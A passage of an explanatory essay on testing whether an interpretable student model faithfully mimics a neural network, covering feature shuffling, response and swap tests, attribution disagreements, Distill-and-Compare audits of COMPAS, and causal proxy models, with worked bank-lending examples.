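In the counterexample from Lakkaraju and Bastani, x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The teacher's output depends only on the sign of x₂ and the student's only on the sign of x₁, so they agree on 100% of the held-out inputs.

For the shuffling test, the analyst randomly redistributes the x₁ values among the inputs. Each feature still follows the same bell curve, but neither gives any information about the other. Both are positive for a quarter of the inputs and both are negative for another quarter, so agreement falls to 50%.

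The response test identifies the feature each model uses. If x₁ and x₂ both start at 1, changing x₁ alone to −1 changes only the student's output, while changing x₂ alone to −1 changes only the teacher's.

Results for real models are harder to interpret. The bank's tree could test the right features and still match the network badly on shuffled applications, because the algorithm chose the tree's three tests to suit common applications. High agreement can also hide a difference in how the two models use an input. Suppose the analyst switches the recorded gender on 10,000 applications. The network changes 100 of its decisions, and the tree, which doesn't test gender, changes none. Agreement can move by at most one percentage point, say from 92% to 91%. The response test measures only the changes, and the tree reproduces none of the network's 100.

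If the student fails, the analyst can add shuffled inputs to the distillation set and refit the student. In the example, x₁ would then be useless for predicting the teacher's output, and the new student would have to use x₂. TREPAN's unrealistic queries also help it tell apart features that normally vary together.

### Inputs that could not occur

Shuffling can produce unrealistic cases, such as a pregnant man or an applicant with no income and an enormous mortgage. The network's outputs for these cases affect nobody, and they may be erratic because the training data contained nothing similar. The tree might then fail the test only because it doesn't reproduce meaningless outputs.

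A result in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) helps to explain when this matters. For a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling feature j increases the total squared error by an average of

2βⱼ² · Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²,

where βⱼ is the feature's weight and x̄ⱼ its average. The increase depends only on the weight and on how widely the feature varies. Unfamiliar combinations cause no trouble, because a linear model follows the same straight line outside the data. A neural network can behave differently there, so a shuffling test measures both its use of the feature and its behaviour on inputs unlike any it learned from.

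*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three alternatives to free shuffling and reports that they reduce or eliminate the problem. Two, conditional model reliance and knockoffs, use replacement values that preserve the correlations between features. The third restricts the design of plots that show how the output responds to small step changes in a feature.

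Realistic replacements make the tests less powerful. If x₁ always equals x₂, the only realistic replacement for x₁ is its current value, so the analyst can't change anything. Suppose instead that the two features have a correlation of 0.9, and that the teacher and student agree on 86% of real inputs. If the analyst replaces each x₁ with a random draw from its distribution given x₂, the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, so agreement is still 86% and measuring fidelity again adds nothing. The response test still works because it compares each model's output on the same input before and after the replacement. The student's output changes for 20% of inputs and the teacher's for none.

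The analyst has to decide which inputs matter for the claim. To test whether the network treats women differently from otherwise identical men, she can switch the gender on real applications, and most of the altered applications could occur in practice. If two features are always equal, it may not matter which one the network uses, unless they could differ in future or the law forbids using one of them.

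### Why comparing attributions is weaker

The analyst could also calculate attributions for both models and check whether they match, instead of changing features herself. Yuan and colleagues describe this comparison, usually made with SHAP values, as measuring *internal fidelity*. The name is misleading because SHAP uses only a model's outputs.

One difficulty is that attribution methods often disagree about the same model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had encountered disagreements. They then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs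 put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. But LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely when they scored whole segments of images, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Some disagreement between methods is reasonable, because they measure different things. A slope describes the effect of a small change, while a SHAP value compares an input with a set of others. The analyst can avoid part of the problem by using the same method for both models. But the conclusion may still depend on the method, and someone who wants the student to pass could choose the most favourable one. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses suggested that people resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

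Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree about a network when they train it. Two methods may therefore agree about a network because its developers trained it to make them agree.

The other difficulty is that even exact attributions may not answer the question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline set of inputs. It is *linear* if, for an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own term. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline input.

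A bank example shows why these properties don't help. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000, the baseline is an income of 20,000, and two models use only income:

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 1 |

Both models give the applicant a score of 2, and any complete attribution method assigns 2 to her income in both. But earning more would raise her score in model A and lower it in model B. If A were the teacher and B the student, advice based on the student would be wrong for this applicant, even though the two models' outputs and attributions for her match.

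Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near an input and any attribution value, a moderately flexible class of models contains a model with both. For example, suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Their accuracy on models where it would raise the output and their accuracy on models where it would lower it can't be guaranteed to add up to more than 100%, the total that random guessing achieves.

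This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, so attributions could still be useful for typical models. But in a very simple family of curves, the attribution had the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of models. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. LIME and plain slopes could do better on simple tabular data, but no method was much better than guessing on images.

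*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds a different limit, which applies even to extremely simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring the whole group instead of dividing credit among its members.

If the same exact method and baseline give different attributions for teacher and student, the two models must differ somewhere. They may still behave identically near the applicant, because the difference could come from their outputs on the baseline. Querying the models directly avoids this ambiguity. To find the correct answers in their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of an input, changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. Doing this for all forty of the bank's features would take 800 queries per applicant, which requires little compute for a network the bank owns.

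### When the auditor cannot query the teacher

Outside auditors often have only a list of past scores, so they can't run shuffling or response tests. Tan and colleagues designed *Distill-and-Compare* for this situation. It trains a student to predict the scores and a second model to predict the true outcomes, using the same people and features. Both models are additive, with some pairwise terms, so the auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. If the scores aren't on a scale that matches the outcomes, the auditor first transforms them so that the curves don't differ because of units.

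Tan and colleagues tested the method on a known formula. The formula scores the risk that a person stopped by the New York police is carrying a weapon, with three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. They applied it to 126,457 stops with 40 recorded features. The student recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero. A simple additive student can therefore find the right features among many if the data include all of them and no other feature can take their place.

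Nobody outside the company knew how COMPAS used its inputs. The curves for the number of earlier offences and for ages between 20 and 70 largely agreed. At ages 18 and 19, the student predicted low risk, although reoffending was most common at about that age. It also rated women as riskier than their outcomes justified, and showed a larger difference between African American and Caucasian defendants than the outcomes did.

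Tan and colleagues argue that where the two models agree, the student is more likely to describe the score faithfully. Agreement is limited evidence, however, because correlated features can distort both models in the same way. The differences between the models are also uncertain, because only 3% of the sample was between 18 and 20 and the student may have used race in place of information missing from the data.

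The statistical test that pointed to missing features in the COMPAS data compares the errors of the student and the outcome model. If the score uses an absent feature that also helps to predict outcomes, the two models should tend to make large errors for the same people. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the intervals included zero or came within about 0.01 of it. More data would probably not have reduced the student's error much. Adding 3,000 people reduced its typical error on COMPAS only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training it on 1,000 people increased the error only to 2.1.

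The test can't detect every missing feature. If a lender's score penalised applicants for something unrelated to repayment, omitting that feature would cause errors in the student but not in the outcome model, so the two models' errors need not be correlated. An auditor would probably most want to know about this kind of feature. Errors can also be correlated when no feature is missing, if both models miss the same complicated interaction. This is less likely for COMPAS, because random forests can represent such interactions but predicted the scores and outcomes no better.

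### Training a proxy on the teacher's responses

A developer who can query the teacher can train the student on the teacher's responses to changes in the input. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, did this for language models that predict a restaurant review's star rating. They used 2,299 reviews along with versions that people had edited to change what the reviewer thought of the food, service, noise or ambiance, for a total of 15,089 texts. The teacher's response to a change is its output for the edited version minus its output for the original.

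The proxy learns to match the teacher's outputs on both ordinary and edited reviews. One version receives the original review with a code such as "change food to negative" and has to produce the teacher's output for the edited review. The other version receives no code. Instead, the researchers replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a different review that criticises the food. To match the teacher, this version has to store information about food in that part.

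The researchers then ran a response test on reviews they hadn't used for training. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual changes in the teacher's output, for a teacher based on the language model BERT:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression on the four aspects, also trained on edited reviews | 0.73 |
| Proxy trained with a code, using similar reviews instead of edits | 0.63 |
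| Either proxy, trained on edited reviews | 0.45 |

The logistic regression had access to the edited reviews but hardly improved, so the new training objective probably mattered more than the extra data. The regression is also the only student in the table that a person could easily read. The proxies have the teacher's architecture and start from its weights, so the result doesn't show that a simple student could do as well. They can be used to answer questions about the four aspects, but nobody can tell how they work by reading them.

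Running edited reviews through the teacher itself often worked just as well as using a proxy. In this method, GPT-3 wrote the edited version of each review. For a teacher based on GPT-2, the error was 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the proxy with a replaced internal state. For an older type of network, the GPT-3 method had the lower error, 0.49 against 0.54. A proxy is therefore most useful when queries to the teacher are expensive or good edits are hard to produce. The human edits are themselves approximate, because a person who rewrites the comments about food may also change the tone of the review.

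### Comparing internal structure

The swap test uses what researchers call an *interchange intervention*. They run a model on input a, save the values of some internal part, and put those values into the same model while it processes input b. The output shows what that part contributes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, train a student so that its output after each swap matches the teacher's. If N is a part of the student and M is the matching part of the teacher, the added loss is

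Σ ℓ( T(b; M ← a), s(b; N ← a) ),

where T(b; M ← a) is the teacher's output on b with the values of M taken from a, and s is the student.

In the researchers' example, the models fill the gap in "I ate some …" after receiving internal values from a sentence about water becoming solid. The teacher predicts "pizza" and the student "salad", so training adjusts the student. The teacher was a BERT model with 12 layers, and the students had three or six. The researchers matched each student layer to one or more teacher layers in advance.

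With the new loss, the best six-layer student's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts missing words, fell from 15.69 to 13.45. Its average score on a set of language tasks rose from 75.80 to 77.14. These results measure how well the student performs, but they don't establish that student and teacher respond alike to swaps outside the training data, which someone seeking an explanation would need to know.

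Later work uses the term "causal distillation" in a weaker sense. In *Causal Distillation* (2025), a small language model learns to reproduce GPT-4's written explanations of why evidence supports or contradicts a claim. Training compares only the text of the explanations, so the student could learn to write convincing ones without using the evidence as GPT-4 does.

The result of an internal comparison can also depend on what is measured. When Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences from prompts, the size of the change in the final internal state was closely correlated across their open models (a median r² of 0.843), but how far the change pointed towards one answer or the other was much less correlated (0.201). Measuring only the size would have made the models seem to work much more similarly than they did.

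A decision tree has no layers, but its conditions can be compared with parts of the network's activations. The analyst could use a linear probe to look for the part that represents missed payments. Because a probe can find information that the network never uses, she would also need to test the effect of changing that part. She could take an applicant who has never missed a payment, insert that part of the activations from someone who has, and compare the network's new decision with the tree's decision for an applicant with a missed payment. If the network's decision doesn't change when the tree's does, the tree may be wrong about missed payments, or the network may also represent them elsewhere.

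### What remains unproved after every test

Suppose the tree passes all four tests, and the analyst finds no difference in response across 1,000 randomly chosen changes. She can then be 95% confident that the models respond differently to fewer than 0.3% of such changes. She still learns little about rare applicants, such as the broker's clients, or about changes she didn't include.

She also can't test every combination of forty features. Two models can respond identically to every change of one or two features but differ when three change together. Only a proof that covers every input can rule this out, such as the proof for trees that exactly reproduce random forests.

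The swap test's result is also uncertain because it depends on how the analyst matches the tree's conditions to parts of the network. Among thousands of activations, a search may find a match by chance, so she should choose the match on one set of applications and test it on another. Even then, the network could use a different calculation that responds the same way to the swaps she tried. The results apply only to the version of the network she tested, so she would have to repeat the tests if the bank retrained it.
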